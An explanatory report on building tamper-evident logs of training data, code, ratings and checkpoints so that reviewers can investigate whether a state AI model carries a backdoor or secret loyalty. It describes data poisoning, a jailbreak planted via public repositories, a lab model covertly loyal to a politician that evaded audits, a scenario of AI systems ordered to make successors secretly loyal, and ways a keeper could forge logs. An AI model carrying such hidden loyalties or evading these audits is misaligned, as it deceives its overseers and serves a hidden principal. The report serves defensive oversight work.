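# Tamper-evident records of training data, code and checkpoints in government AI programs

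## What a later reviewer of a state AI model needs to establish

A tamper-evident training record documents how an organization made an artificial intelligence (AI) model and lets a reviewer detect whether anyone has since altered or destroyed part of the record. It covers the training data, the code that processed the data, and the copies of the model that developers saved during training. Engineers build these records with long-established computer security tools, such as cryptographic logs and digital signatures, and newer methods for repeating parts of a training run.

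Governments that train their own models have a particular reason to keep tamper-evident records of the training. A state could train a model for its ministries or armed forces to behave in undisclosed ways, such as consistently favoring whoever controls the program. If someone suspects this years later, a court, legislature or successor government will have the finished model and want to know what went into it. Examining the model is rarely enough to find out, because of how developers make models.

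### How developers make a model

A model of this kind is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine its output for any input. A training procedure, not a programmer, sets the weights by working through examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages of this procedure.

Developers first collect text and other data, much of it from the internet, and filter out duplicates and harmful material. In pretraining, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model predicts each token from the ones before it. In each training step, the model makes a batch of predictions, then an algorithm works out how a small change in each weight would have improved them and makes those changes. Many such steps, run over weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized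 chips, produce a base model with a broad stock of information.

Post-training turns the base model into something an office can use. In supervised fine-tuning, developers continue training the model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, and a scoring procedure rewards some and penalizes others based on human preferences or automatic checks, such as checking a mathematical result. Developers increasingly use synthetic data at this stage. Some of it comes from other AI models, so an older model's outputs may help shape a new one.

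Engineers deploy the model with other software, such as filters that block certain inputs, and often continue fine-tuning it afterwards. The model a ministry uses in its third year may therefore have different weights from the one it launched. Someone with the right access can change the model's behavior at any of these stages, and fine-tuning takes much less data and computing power than pretraining.

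A reviewer can search ordinary software for the instruction that causes a given behavior, but a model has no such instruction. Each training example slightly changes a great many weights, later examples change the same weights again, and the final weights don't show which document had which effect. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, says that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." Researchers can find internal patterns that correspond to recognizable concepts, even in models with billions of weights, but this gives a partial picture, and the survey counts false confidence among the method's risks. They can also estimate which training examples influenced a given output, but that requires the training data, so the reviewer still needs the record. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) warns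 that an attacker can bias a model with poisoned examples and leave "no obvious fingerprints in the final system."

### Hidden behavior, backdoors and secret loyalties

A hidden behavior is something a model learned to do in training that nobody has disclosed to its users and overseers. A backdoor is a hidden behavior that appears only when a particular trigger is present, such as a phrase, a date or a string of characters in a file. Banerjee and Aarne report a case from 2025 in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on data that included this text, and users could then get past the model's safety restrictions, though the backdoor did not favor any particular person or group.

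A secret loyalty is a hidden behavior that someone deliberately put into a model and that advances the interests of a particular actor, the principal. The research agenda *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* gives a hostile state and an executive at an AI company as examples of principals. In a state program, the principal could just as easily be a minister, a head of state or the official in charge of the training.

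Outsiders have difficulty telling whether anyone intended a model's behavior. In July 2025 observers noticed that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, consulted Musk's stated views before it answered some politically sensitive questions. The company called this unintended and attributed it to the model's knowledge of its own origin. This explanation is hard to check from the model's answers alone, but a reviewer with the training data could at least look for examples that would have taught the model to do it.

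The agenda sorts secret loyalties along two dimensions. The first is how widely the loyalty activates, from only on a password or other fixed signal to any interaction that offers an opening. The second is the range of actions the model can take, from a single act the attacker specified in advance to whatever the model judges most useful to the principal. If the principal is an interior minister, a model with a loyalty narrow in both respects might insert one specific security flaw into a program whenever a certain code word appears. A model with a loyalty broad in both would search every police file and draft law it handled for a chance to help the minister, and would choose how to do so. A loyalty can also be narrow in one respect and broad in the other. A password could unlock open-ended help, or the model could watch everything for the minister's name and respond with only one kind of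 act, such as dropping the item from a summary.

According to the essay *how secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats*, an attacker who builds a standard backdoor fixes both the trigger and the response at training time, while one who instills a loyalty supplies a general goal and leaves the model to work out the actions. A reviewer looking for a broad loyalty therefore cannot count on finding the later misconduct spelled out in the training data. The essay says such a loyalty would probably take more poisoned data than a simple backdoor. A commenter disagreed, arguing that a capable model already knows who the principal is and what that person would want, so a small number of examples might be enough. The size of the difference is still an open empirical question.

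Banerjee and Aarne think basic backdoors are already feasible. They judge that models still lack the awareness and agency needed for the most sophisticated loyalties, but may acquire both in the near future. Researchers have produced narrow loyalties in the laboratory. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes a model that was secretly loyal to a politician. It encouraged users to act on extreme views when this would benefit the politician, and otherwise behaved as a normal assistant. Auditors who could only question the model had little success in uncovering the loyalty.

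### When the suspect keeps the record

Much of the work on tampering assumes that the developer is honest and someone else is the attacker. Banerjee and Aarne list nation-states, insiders, misaligned AI agents and terrorist organizations as the likely attackers. *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning*, from Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI, has a similar list. If the attacker is a foreign intelligence service or a rogue employee, the developer wants to catch them and has good reason to keep good logs.

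Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) identifies heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects as the people most likely to use advanced AI to seize power, and in a state program they can all belong to one chain of command. An official with a motive to tamper with the records may also direct the staff who write the logs, decide what to classify, and have a say over the evaluators, who face a conflict of interest if they too work for the executive branch.

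Forethought compares a secretly loyal model to a human spy. Investigators of a spy can question colleagues and handlers. But in one of Forethought's scenarios, a company's chief executive has replaced the staff with obedient AI systems and orders them to make the next generation secretly loyal. No other human knows, so no engineer could testify, and the records might be the only trace. This scenario requires AI systems much more advanced than those of April 2025, when Forethought published it. Existing systems would be enough for a cruder version, in which an official pressures a few contractors to slip examples into a fine-tuning set. For both, Forethought proposes that auditors examine the model, its training data and the code used to train it. That is only worth doing if the data and code they receive are the ones actually used.

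A new government that wants to convict its predecessor could plant poisoned documents in the archive, just as the predecessor could have removed them. A record that neither can change unnoticed protects an honest program against a false accusation.

### Hash, commitment and digital signature

A hash is a short fingerprint that a public formula computes from a file's content. One common formula, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into 64 characters. For example, the SHA-256 hash of a file containing only the word "hello" begins 2cf24dba, but with a capital H it begins 185f8db3. Any change to a file changes its hash, and no one can feasibly find a second file with the same hash. Anyone who has the authentic hash can therefore check a copy of the file from any source, even one they distrust.

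A commitment is a published value that fixes the content of a file while the file itself stays secret until later. Suppose an office prints the full hash of its "hello" file in a newspaper and locks the file in a safe. When the office opens the safe three years later, anyone with the old newspaper can hash the file and compare the two values. They will match if the file still reads "hello" and differ if an official has changed it to "Hello". A reader could discover the content of a file this short by hashing every word in the dictionary until one matched, so the office should add a long random number to the file before hashing it. A secret state program can use this method to commit to classified training data without showing anyone the documents.

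A digital signature ties a hash to a signer. The signer holds a secret number, the private key, and publishes a matching public key. The signer uses the private key to compute a signature for a particular hash, and anyone with the public key can verify that the holder of the private key produced it. If the head of the data office signs the hash that begins 2cf24dba, she cannot easily deny later that she approved that file, unless someone stole her key.

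Hashing, publishing and signing a file do not make its content true, because an official can do all three to a false file as easily as to a true one. A hash stored with the file gives no protection, because whoever replaces the file can also replace the hash. If the office makes a commitment only after a scandal breaks, it fixes the version that exists by then, which someone may already have altered.

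### One model and four questions

Suppose that an invented state trains a national model and puts it to work in its ministries. Three years later, after a change of government, a parliamentary inquiry appoints a reviewer to examine a claim that the model favors the former interior minister. She has the weights now in service, the archive of the training run, and whatever hashes the program published at the time. The main training run had these dimensions:

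| Feature of the run | Figure |
|---|---|
| Parameters (individual weights) | 1 trillion |
| Training tokens | 20 trillion |
| Documents | about 20 billion |
| Training steps | 100,000 |
| Checkpoints (saved copies from which training can resume) | one every 100 steps |
| Segments between checkpoints | 1,000 |
| Average documents per segment | about 20 million |

The size is realistic. *Every Step Evolves* (2025) presents Ring-1T, an openly released model with one trillion parameters. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 688-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on about 8.5 trillion tokens.

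The reviewer has four things to establish:

1. Is the record unaltered?
2. Is it complete?
3. Does it match the weights?
4. Would its contents reveal a hidden behavior?

Establishing one of these does not guarantee that the reviewer can establish the next. Suppose someone in the ministry removed 250 incriminating documents from the archive last month. If the program published a commitment to the data during training, the hash of the remaining files will no longer match it. The reviewer will then know that the archive has changed, but she may not learn what is missing.

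Matching hashes can show that the recorded files are unchanged, but a reviewer also needs to establish that the record is complete. Even if every file matches its hash, the program may have fine-tuned the model over a weekend on a machine that kept no log. Part of the model's history would then be missing, although nobody had altered the record.

The archive could also be a truthful and full account of a model other than the one in service. A program might train a clean model for the archive but give the ministries a loyal one. It might also list data that it never used. To rule out these possibilities, the reviewer has to connect the record to the weights. She can repeat some of the 1,000 segments and compare each result with the next checkpoint, and she can check that the weights in service match the final weights in the record. If she could repeat the entire run exactly and arrive at the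 weights in service, she would also know that no unrecorded training had shaped them. If her budget covers only a few segments, she has to look for omissions separately.

Suppose, finally, that the archive passes on all three counts, so the reviewer has 20 billion genuine documents. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic needed only 250 malicious documents to put a backdoor into models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The experiment did not include a trillion-parameter model, but if 250 were enough there too, she would be looking for one document in every 80 million. Reading the whole archive at one second per document would take one person more than 600 years. Software is faster, but someone has to specify what it should search for, and poisoned data can look harmless. Finding examples that would teach a model to favor the minister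 would give the inquiry its evidence. If the search finds none, the claim against the program remains unproven, but the reviewer still cannot certify that the model is clean.

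## Logs that cannot be rewritten without detection

A published hash lets people detect changes to one file. The invented state's training run uses billions of documents over several months, and an official could try to rewrite any of them long afterwards. An office can enter the files in a log, a list that grows only at its end, and link the entries by hashes so that one short value is enough to detect a change to any of them. Researchers worked out the main methods in the early 1990s, and the Chrome web browser has relied on them since 2015.

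### Tamper-evident, tamper-proof and write-once records

An official can alter or destroy a tamper-evident record, but not without leaving a sign of it. No technique can make a record tamper-proof, meaning impossible to alter, when a dishonest keeper controls the disks, so a program facing that risk can only make its records tamper-evident. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), Crosby and Wallach call it impractical to stop a hostile keeper from altering or destroying digital records, and aim only to detect it. Policy documents often use the stronger term anyway. Banerjee and Aarne, for example, ask AI developers for "tamper-proof logging".

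Access control and write-once storage make tampering harder, but neither lets a reviewer three years later check that it didn't happen. Access control determines who may open or change a file. It can stop outsiders and junior staff, but the head of a program can order an administrator to grant permission. Write-once storage accepts new data and refuses to overwrite old data. Many commercial products enforce this with software on ordinary hard disks, so an insider with full privileges and physical access can get around it. Crosby and Wallach point out that the security of such a device depends on its correct operation. The reviewer has to trust that it operated correctly. An official could also replace the whole device with one that holds a different history.

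*How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) begins with the laboratory notebook, which inventors use to prove when they had an idea. Its pages are numbered and sewn in, the inventor leaves none blank, and a notary may stamp it at intervals. Anyone who tears out or inserts a page leaves a visible trace. A digital file has no binding or ink, so Haber and Stornetta looked for a way to get the same effect from the data alone.

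### Hash chains

Their solution was to include information from earlier documents in the time-stamp of each new one. The simplest version of this idea is a hash chain. The keeper hashes the first entry, joins the result to the second entry and hashes the two together, then continues in the same way. If X₁, X₂ and so on are the entries, H is the hash formula and ‖ means "joined end to end", the chain is:

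C₁ = H(X₁)
C₂ = H(C₁ ‖ X₂)
C₃ = H(C₂ ‖ X₃)

In a log of eight entries, C₈ depends on all of them. If an official changes a word in X₃, C₃ changes, and so does every later value up to C₈. Anyone who wrote down the original C₈ can recompute the chain and see that the log has changed. The same happens if the official removes X₃, inserts an entry before it, or swaps it with X₄.

Checking a single entry in a long chain can require a lot of data. To show that X₃ belongs to the chain that ends in C₈, the keeper has to supply C₂, X₃ and a hash for every later entry. Crosby and Wallach calculated that in a log of 80 million events, the proof for a randomly chosen event would take 40 million hashes on average, or about 800 megabytes. For the example's 20 billion documents, with 32-byte hashes, the average proof would be 320 gigabytes.

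### Merkle trees

Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992), in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, reduced this cost by arranging the hashes in a tree. Ralph Merkle, after whom engineers name the structure, had earlier used one to authenticate a directory of encryption keys. The keeper hashes each entry, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and repeats this until only one value remains. With eight entries the tree looks like this:

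```
                  top hash
                /           \
        h1234                   h5678
       /     \                 /     \
   h12         h34         h56         h78
  /   \       /   \       /   \       /   \
 h1   h2     h3   h4     h5   h6     h7   h8
 |    |      |    |      |    |      |    |
 X1   X2     X3   X4     X5   X6     X7   X8
```

Here h3 is the hash of entry X3, h34 is the hash of h3 and h4 joined, and so on up to the top hash. A change to any entry changes every hash on the path above it, including the top hash.

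An inclusion proof shows that a given entry is in the log. Suppose the reviewer has the top hash from a source she trusts, and the archive has given her X3. The keeper also sends her h4, h12 and h5678, and she takes these steps:

1. She hashes X3 to get h3.
2. She joins h3 and h4 and hashes them to get h34.
3. She joins h12 and h34 and hashes them to get h1234.
4. She joins h1234 and h5678 and hashes them to get a top hash.

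If her result equals the trusted top hash, X3 is the document that was third in the log when the keeper computed that hash. If someone has altered X3 since then, the keeper cannot find hashes to send her that would produce a match, because that would require finding two different inputs with the same hash.

A proof for one of eight entries takes three hashes, and each doubling of the number of entries adds one more. The example's 20 billion documents fall between 2³⁴ (about 17 billion) and 2³⁵ (about 34 billion), so a proof for any one of them takes at most 35 hashes, or 1,120 bytes at 32 bytes per hash.

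Building the tree also takes little compute. Crosby and Wallach's 2009 prototype handled 10,500 entries per second on one processor core when another machine did the signing. At that speed, a single core would need about 22 days for 20 billion documents, and the work is easy to split across cores.

A consistency proof shows that a new version of the log contains the whole of an old version, unchanged and in the same order. Suppose the reviewer noted the top hash when the log had six entries, and it now has eight. The keeper sends her h1234, h56 and h78. She hashes h1234 with h56, which should give the old top hash. She then hashes h56 with h78 to get h5678, and h1234 with h5678, which should give the new top hash. If both results match, she knows that the first six entries are unchanged, without having seen any of them. If the keeper had changed X2 in the meantime, h1234 would be different,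 and the keeper could not find one set of values that produces both top hashes.

*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling), the current specification for public logs of web certificates, gives the maximum size of a consistency proof as ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 1 hashes for a log of n entries. For the full log in the example, that is at most 36 hashes, so even a checker with very little storage can follow it.

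### Rebuilt logs and split views

All of these checks compare the log with an earlier top hash. If only the keeper has a copy of that hash, the keeper can remove the 250 incriminating documents, rebuild the tree from the rest and present the new top hash as the original. Every inclusion proof will then work. Signatures don't help, because the keeper has the key and can sign the new version too. Haber and Stornetta recognized this weakness in their own scheme, where a dishonest service could prepare a fake chain longer than even the most suspicious challenger would check.

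Rebuilding also takes little computation. If a token is about four bytes of text, the example's training data is about 80 terabytes. A processor core that hashes one gigabyte per second would hash it all in about a day.

A keeper can also maintain two logs and show one to a parliamentary committee and the other to the ministry's auditors, which engineers call a split view. Each group receives valid proofs and sees a log that only grows, so neither can discover the deception without comparing top hashes with the other. Laurie and colleagues concede that a misbehaving log can defeat their auditing methods this way, and say that users must therefore treat each log as a trusted third party unless there is some additional mechanism.

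Some older secure logs were designed for an honest keeper whose machine might later be taken over by an intruder, and they protected only the entries made before the takeover. In a state program the keeper may be dishonest from the first entry, so the top hash has to be sent outside the keeper's control as soon as it is computed, and everyone has to receive the same hash.

### Log witnesses and outside publication

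A log witness is an independent party that countersigns the top hash. It keeps the last hash it signed and the number of entries in the log at the time. When the keeper asks for a new signature, the witness signs only if the keeper provides a valid consistency proof from the old version to the new one. The witness doesn't need to see any entries, and it stores only a few dozen bytes. A keeper who has rewritten an old entry can't produce the proof, so an honest witness will refuse to sign.

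The reviewer then accepts a top hash only if enough witnesses have signed it. Suppose there are five witnesses and she requires three signatures. Any two groups of three share at least one member, so the keeper could get two conflicting versions accepted only if at least one witness signed both. If she requires four signatures, any two groups share at least three members, and the keeper would have to corrupt at least three of the five. The stricter rule also means that two offline or uncooperative witnesses, rather than three, are enough to block new top hashes.

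Haber and Stornetta proposed an early form of witnessing in which a fixed formula uses the document's hash to select which members of a large group must sign. A forger can't choose the signers, and so has to keep altering the document until the formula happens to select only corrupt ones. If one member in ten is corrupt and ten signatures are required, this takes about ten billion attempts on average. The protection depends on a large pool of possible signers, which a classified program may not have.

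Publishing a log's top hash in a newspaper puts it in front of far more people than any panel of witnesses would. Bayer and colleagues suggested doing this daily in an advertisement. Libraries in many places would keep the paper on microfilm, and a forger would have to alter every copy. Surety, a time-stamping company, later printed hashes in *The New York Times*. In *Inventors of Blockchain Explain Project's Humble Beginnings, Sound Warnings About Its Future*, an article from New York's society of accountants (NYSSCPA), one of the inventors says the printed number depends on every bit of every request Surety had received since 1995. According to Surety's *Advantages of Using AbsoluteProof*, customers can check a stamp against the newspaper without the company's help, so the evidence could outlast the company.

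Publication fixes only the entries already in the log. If the example's run lasts 100 days and the program publishes once a week, the keeper can rewrite up to seven days of entries, or about 70 of the 1,000 segments, before the next issue appears. Witnesses can sign more often, for instance at every checkpoint, which limits the keeper to rewriting a single segment.

Someone also has to audit the log. Crosby and Wallach stress that a keeper who knows nobody will ever audit a particular top hash can tamper with the entries behind it undetected. Auditors don't have to examine everything, because random checks will almost certainly catch a keeper who tampers regularly, as long as the keeper can't predict them.

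Over the decades that a record has to last, mathematicians may also find a way to produce two files with the same hash. In 1991 Haber and Stornetta cited a hash formula called MD4 as reasonably secure, and cryptographers broke it within a few years. An office can protect old records by stamping them again with a stronger formula before the old one fails. Bayer and colleagues corrected the first description of this method by requiring the office to stamp the document together with its old certificate, since the certificate alone contains only the weakened hash. Someone must therefore read and hash an entire 80-terabyte training archive again while the files still exist.

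### Certificate Transparency

The largest practical test of such logs comes from the web. When someone visits a bank's website, the browser checks a certificate, a signed file used to confirm that the site's encryption key belongs to the owner of that web address. Companies and agencies called certificate authorities issue these files. If an authority issues one to the wrong party, that party can impersonate the bank, and the bank may never find out. In 2011 intruders broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and used its keys to issue hundreds of false certificates.

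Engineers responded with Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs built on Merkle trees. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes technical specifications for the internet, described it first in RFC 6962 and then in RFC 9162 (Laurie et al.). An authority submits each certificate to a log and receives a signed timestamp. Many browsers reject a certificate unless it comes with timestamps from at least two logs. Website owners search the logs for certificates they never ordered. If a log operator signs a timestamp and then leaves the certificate out of the log, the timestamp is evidence against the operator.

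On September 14, 2015, a certificate authority owned by the security company Symantec issued a preliminary certificate for google.com that Google had not requested. Somogyi and Eijdenberg (2015), in *Improved Digital Certificate Security*, report that Google discovered it in the logs and that Symantec attributed it to internal testing. Symantec investigated and disclosed 23 unauthorized test certificates. Sleevi (2015), in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*, reports that Google then found several more questionable certificates in a few minutes, using only the logs. A second Symantec audit found another 164, along with 2,458 for domains that nobody had ever registered. Google could contradict Symantec's first account because other organizations ran the logs containing the evidence. Google later demanded that Symantec log every certificate it issued.

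In a later, less reassuring case, a certificate authority called Fina issued twelve unauthorized certificates between February 2024 and August 2025 for 1.1.1.1, an internet address that belongs to the network company Cloudflare. The certificates were in public logs, but Cloudflare did not notice them until outsiders reported them in September 2025, although it operates such logs itself and runs a service that warns customers about unauthorized certificates. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) explains that the company's alerts did not cover certificates for numerical addresses, and that the company handled too many names for staff to review the results by hand. It also calls the discovery lucky, because much of the software that connects to 1.1.1.1 does not require certificates to be logged.

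Training data is harder to monitor than certificates. A bank knows which certificates it ordered and will recognize one it didn't. Nobody outside a state AI program has a list of the documents that should be in its training data, so a poisoned document could sit in an intact log for years without anyone recognizing it. The entries are also likely to be secret, which rules out monitoring by outside observers like those who caught Symantec and Fina.

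### Publishing the top hash of a secret log

The top hash of a secret log is a commitment to every entry in it, so a classified program can publish the hash without disclosing any documents.

A hash can reveal a file's content when that content is easy to guess, as with the "hello" file, although Surety tells customers that nobody can gain any information about a file from its hash. A training log contains many easily guessed entries, including settings with only a few usual values, test results that are either "pass" or "fail", and web pages that anyone can download.

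The top hash alone is little help in guessing an entry, because testing the guess would require knowing the rest of the tree. An inclusion proof can expose more because it can contain the hash of another entry. In the eight-entry tree, the proof for X3 contains h4, the hash of X4. If X4 is only a "yes" or "no" recording whether a dataset includes intercepted telephone calls, anyone who receives the proof can hash both words and see which one gives h4.

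As with the "hello" file, the keeper can prevent this by adding a separate long random value to each entry before hashing it, so that h4 = H(r4 ‖ X4). The recipient can't test guesses about X4 as long as r4 remains secret. When a reviewer with the necessary clearance asks for X4, the keeper also gives her r4 so that she can verify the hash. The random value doesn't let the keeper change the entry later without detection, because finding another pair of value and entry with the same hash is as infeasible as finding any other collision. At 32 bytes each, the values for 20 billion documents take up 640 gigabytes, less than a hundredth of the archive.

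Witnesses still learn how many entries the log has, because they need the number to check a consistency proof, and the publication dates may show when a training run began. A program can hide how many entries are real and when training began by adding dummy entries and publishing on a fixed schedule, including in weeks when it trains nothing.

### False entries and missing entries

A log, like a single hash or signature, cannot show that an entry was true when someone wrote it. Crosby and Wallach acknowledge that whoever submits entries could insert garbage. An official in the example could log a clean version of a document but train the model on a poisoned one, and every proof would still be valid.

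How much this matters depends on when the dishonesty begins. Haber and Stornetta use the term "tamper-unpredictable" for documents that nobody has a reason to falsify until long after they are written. A company that timestamps all its correspondence every day can't easily falsify its files when a scandal breaks, because nobody knew at the time which letters would be incriminating. A minister who wants to hide work that staff recorded honestly faces the same difficulty. Officials who planned a secret loyalty from the start don't, since they know what to falsify on the first day. But the log still commits them to one false account, which they can't adjust when a reviewer finds evidence against it.

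If a logged document goes missing, its hash remains in the tree. The reviewer can prove that the document once stood at a particular place in the log and that the keeper can no longer produce it. She can't recover any of its text from the hash, or tell whether it was lost in a disk failure or destroyed deliberately. If a former contractor has kept a copy, the reviewer can hash it and confirm that it is the missing document, but only if the random value for that entry has survived. A second office should hold the random values, because a keeper who destroys them along with the documents makes even a genuine copy impossible to confirm.

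Some deletions are lawful, for example when a court orders a program to erase personal data. Crosby and Wallach describe a way to distinguish these from other deletions. The submitter attaches a label to each entry, such as "must keep", and the keeper includes the labels in the hashes all the way up the tree. The keeper can then delete entries that lack the label and prove that no deleted entry had it. The method depends on the submitter labeling entries correctly, and it protects only the evidence that a document existed. To preserve the content, someone outside the keeper's control has to hold another copy.

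## What has to be recorded: data, code, random seeds and checkpoints

A log protects only what a program enters in it. The reviewer in the invented state wants to know whether anyone trained the national model to favor the former interior minister. Someone could have done this with a training document, a rating, a line of code or a few days of extra fine-tuning, so a usable log needs entries for all of these.

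### Data and every change to it

For raw data, the program has to record where each document came from and when it arrived. Banerjee and Aarne recommend stable web addresses and timestamps, which let the reviewer find out who could have placed a document. Suppose she finds 250 articles that praise the minister. Ordinary collection may explain them if they come from forty newspapers over ten years, but if all 250 arrived one afternoon from a ministry file server, she knows which office to question. The program has to keep the text as well as the address, because web pages change and disappear.

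For data from a contractor, the program can record only when the files arrived. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies, suggests that buyers require a formal certificate stating that the data is free of known compromised material. A supplier who has barely checked the data can truthfully sign such a certificate. Banerjee and Aarne want research on stronger assurances, such as custody records that an auditor can check.

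Filters and other transformations need their own entries. A filter that drops articles critical of the minister would bias the model even if every remaining document were genuine and harmless. To discover this, the reviewer needs the filter's code, its settings and the documents it rejected. Banerjee and Aarne warn that an attacker could replace a good filter with a less accurate one. They suggest planting known malicious samples that a working filter should catch. If the program logs the results of these tests, the reviewer can see when the filter stopped working.

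The NSA guidance advises storing the result of any lasting change to a data item as a new entry and documenting the change. A reviewer can then trace a document from its arrival to its final tokens and find the stage at which a sentence was added or removed.

Synthetic data has no web address, so the program has to record the prompt, the settings and the model that wrote each sample, ideally identified by a hash of its weights. Banerjee and Aarne call the identity of the model critical, because a model can pass traits to another through text that looks harmless. If an older model turns out to be loyal to the minister, the reviewer can find every sample it wrote for the new one. The older model needs a training record too, because without one the reviewer can't trace the loyalty any further back.

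### Ratings and rewards

In post-training, people often compare two answers from the model and choose the better one. An official could teach the model favoritism by reversing the choices on questions about the minister. The record therefore has to contain both answers, the original choice, a code for the rater and any later correction. The NSA guidance recommends signing the data for this stage and having each person sign the revisions they make, so the reviewer could see who reversed a rating. She also needs the raters' written instructions, because honest raters may have been following an order to prefer "respectful" answers about members of the cabinet.

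Developers often use such ratings to train a reward model, a second model that scores outputs automatically. They also build reinforcement-learning environments, software settings where the model attempts tasks and receives scores. An environment might simulate an official's inbox and reward accurate summaries. One line in the scoring code could add a bonus whenever a summary leaves out a complaint about the interior ministry, and no training document would show this. The reviewer needs the reward model and its training record, the environment's code, and the tasks, outputs and scores to find out what conduct earned a reward.

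### Why the program must commit to data before training

A matching hash shows that a dataset is the one the program committed to, but not that the data is harmless. Aguirre and Millet (2024), in *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, describe a prototype that binds the hashes of fine-tuning data and code to the resulting weights. They claim that a verifier could use it to confirm that fine-tuning introduced no backdoors, but they also list detecting poisoned data as future work. The prototype can at most establish which data was used, so someone still has to examine that data.

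The timing of the commitment matters as much as the hash. Suppose the program trains on 250 poisoned documents in March and publishes a hash of its training data in June. It can remove the documents in May, and the cleaned archive will match the hash. If it has to publish the hash in February, it can either include the poisoned documents, where a reviewer could find them, or commit to a clean set and secretly train on another, creating a mismatch that the reviewer might expose by repeating part of the run.

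Developers often change the data during a run, so a program may be unable to commit to all of it before the first step. It can instead commit to each segment's 20 million documents before that segment begins.

Reinforcement learning needs a different procedure because the model produces its outputs during the run. The program can commit beforehand to the starting weights, tasks, environment, reward model and settings, then log each batch of outputs and scores before using them to change the weights.

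### Code, settings and seeds

The entries for code have to cover the developers' own program, the libraries it uses (ready-made code from other people) and the compilers that translate code into instructions for the chips. A tampered library could swap one document in 80 million for a poisoned one on its way to the chips, while every file on disk still matched its hash. The reviewer therefore needs the exact version of every component, identified by hash, to investigate whether the machines did what the visible code describes.

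Training settings include how far each step may move the weights, how many examples a batch contains and how often the run repeats each source. Repetition can matter a great deal, because a government program could train its model on a flattering biography of a minister once or a thousand times.

A random seed is a number from which software generates a sequence that looks random but is the same each time that seed is used. Training software uses seeds to set the initial weights and shuffle the documents. Even with all 20 billion documents, the reviewer can work out which ones the run used in steps 42,001 to 42,100 only if she also has the seed and the shuffling code, or a separate list of every batch.

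### Checkpoints and the cost of storing them

Checkpoints help the reviewer find when a behavior appeared. She can ask the halfway checkpoint the same questions about the minister and, depending on the answers, move to the middle of the earlier or later half. With 1,000 checkpoints, about ten rounds would narrow the search from 20 billion documents to the 20 million in one segment. This works only if she knows how to bring out the behavior, and if it appeared fairly suddenly and then persisted.

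A logged series of checkpoints also helps detect direct tampering with the weights. Banerjee and Aarne note that random changes to the weights cause a sudden jump in the model's prediction errors, which stands out against earlier checkpoints. They worry more about an attacker who trains a poisoned model separately and swaps it in, and recommend signing checkpoints so that a checker can detect the swap.

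These files are very large. A checkpoint from which training can resume contains the weights and the state of the optimizer, the software that calculates how much to change each weight. In one common arrangement, each parameter takes 14 bytes: 2 for a rounded working copy of the weight, 4 for a more precise copy, and 4 each for two running averages of recent adjustments. For the example's one trillion parameters, the sizes are as follows:

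| What the program stores | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | 20 trillion tokens × 4 bytes | 80 terabytes |
| One checkpoint | 1 trillion parameters × 14 bytes | 14 terabytes |
| A checkpoint every 100 steps | 1,000 × 14 terabytes | 14 petabytes |
| A checkpoint at every step | 100,000 × 14 terabytes | 1.4 exabytes |
| A hash of the checkpoint at every step | 100,000 × 32 bytes | 3.2 megabytes |

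The training text takes up less space than six checkpoints. The hashes would fit in an email attachment, but the 1,000 checkpoints would fill 500 hard disks of 28 terabytes each, and a checkpoint at every step would fill 50,000, not counting backups.

Banerjee and Aarne say that a comprehensive audit trail requires a snapshot at every training step. Each snapshot might include the weights before and after the step, the optimizer's state, the settings, the seeds and the batch of data. They expect this to create "major storage bottlenecks" and call for research into a scalable solution.

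A program can save storage by hashing the full state at every step but storing the state only at every hundredth step. If the run lasts 100 days, each step takes about 86 seconds. At one gigabyte per second per processor core, about 160 cores could hash the 14-terabyte state in that time. Those cores would be a small addition to a cluster with tens of thousands of chips, although copying the data out of the chips' memory could slow the training. To examine step 42,050, the reviewer would load the checkpoint from step 42,000, repeat 50 steps and compare the hash of the result with the logged hash.

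The comparison works only if the repeated steps give exactly the same numbers, because even a tiny difference in one weight produces an unrelated hash. Training runs usually don't repeat exactly, as Banerjee and Aarne point out, so the method saves storage only for a program that made its run repeatable from the start. A program can also keep fewer checkpoints. Keeping one in ten shrinks the archive to 1.4 petabytes, but the reviewer can then narrow the search only to 200 million documents instead of 20 million.

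### Approvals

The reviewer will also want to know who was responsible and what they knew. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that more than one person authorize any change to a dataset and any new deployment. The deployment log they propose would include who approved the model, what tests it went through and how it was meant to behave.

A description of the model's intended behavior helps reviewers determine whether a behavior was hidden. If the approved description requires equal treatment of all parties and the model favors a minister, his allies can't later claim that the favoritism was an open policy. Reviewers would still have to establish whether the people who signed the approval knew about the favoritism.

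### Signed models and build records

Software engineers already have formats for parts of this record and are used to documenting provenance, meaning where a piece of software came from and how it was made. AI developers have been slower to do so. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) say that claims about a model's data, code and build environment are rarely cryptographically bound to the files they describe. According to the abstract of a talk at an OpenSSF conference on October 6, AI models are still outside the established provenance frameworks (OpenSSF, 2026).

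*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the Open Source Security Foundation's format for signing models. The signer lists every file in a package, which can include weights, settings and datasets, with its hash and then signs the whole list. The signature doesn't show how the weights were produced, and as of June 2025, fields for the sources of training data were planned but not yet available.

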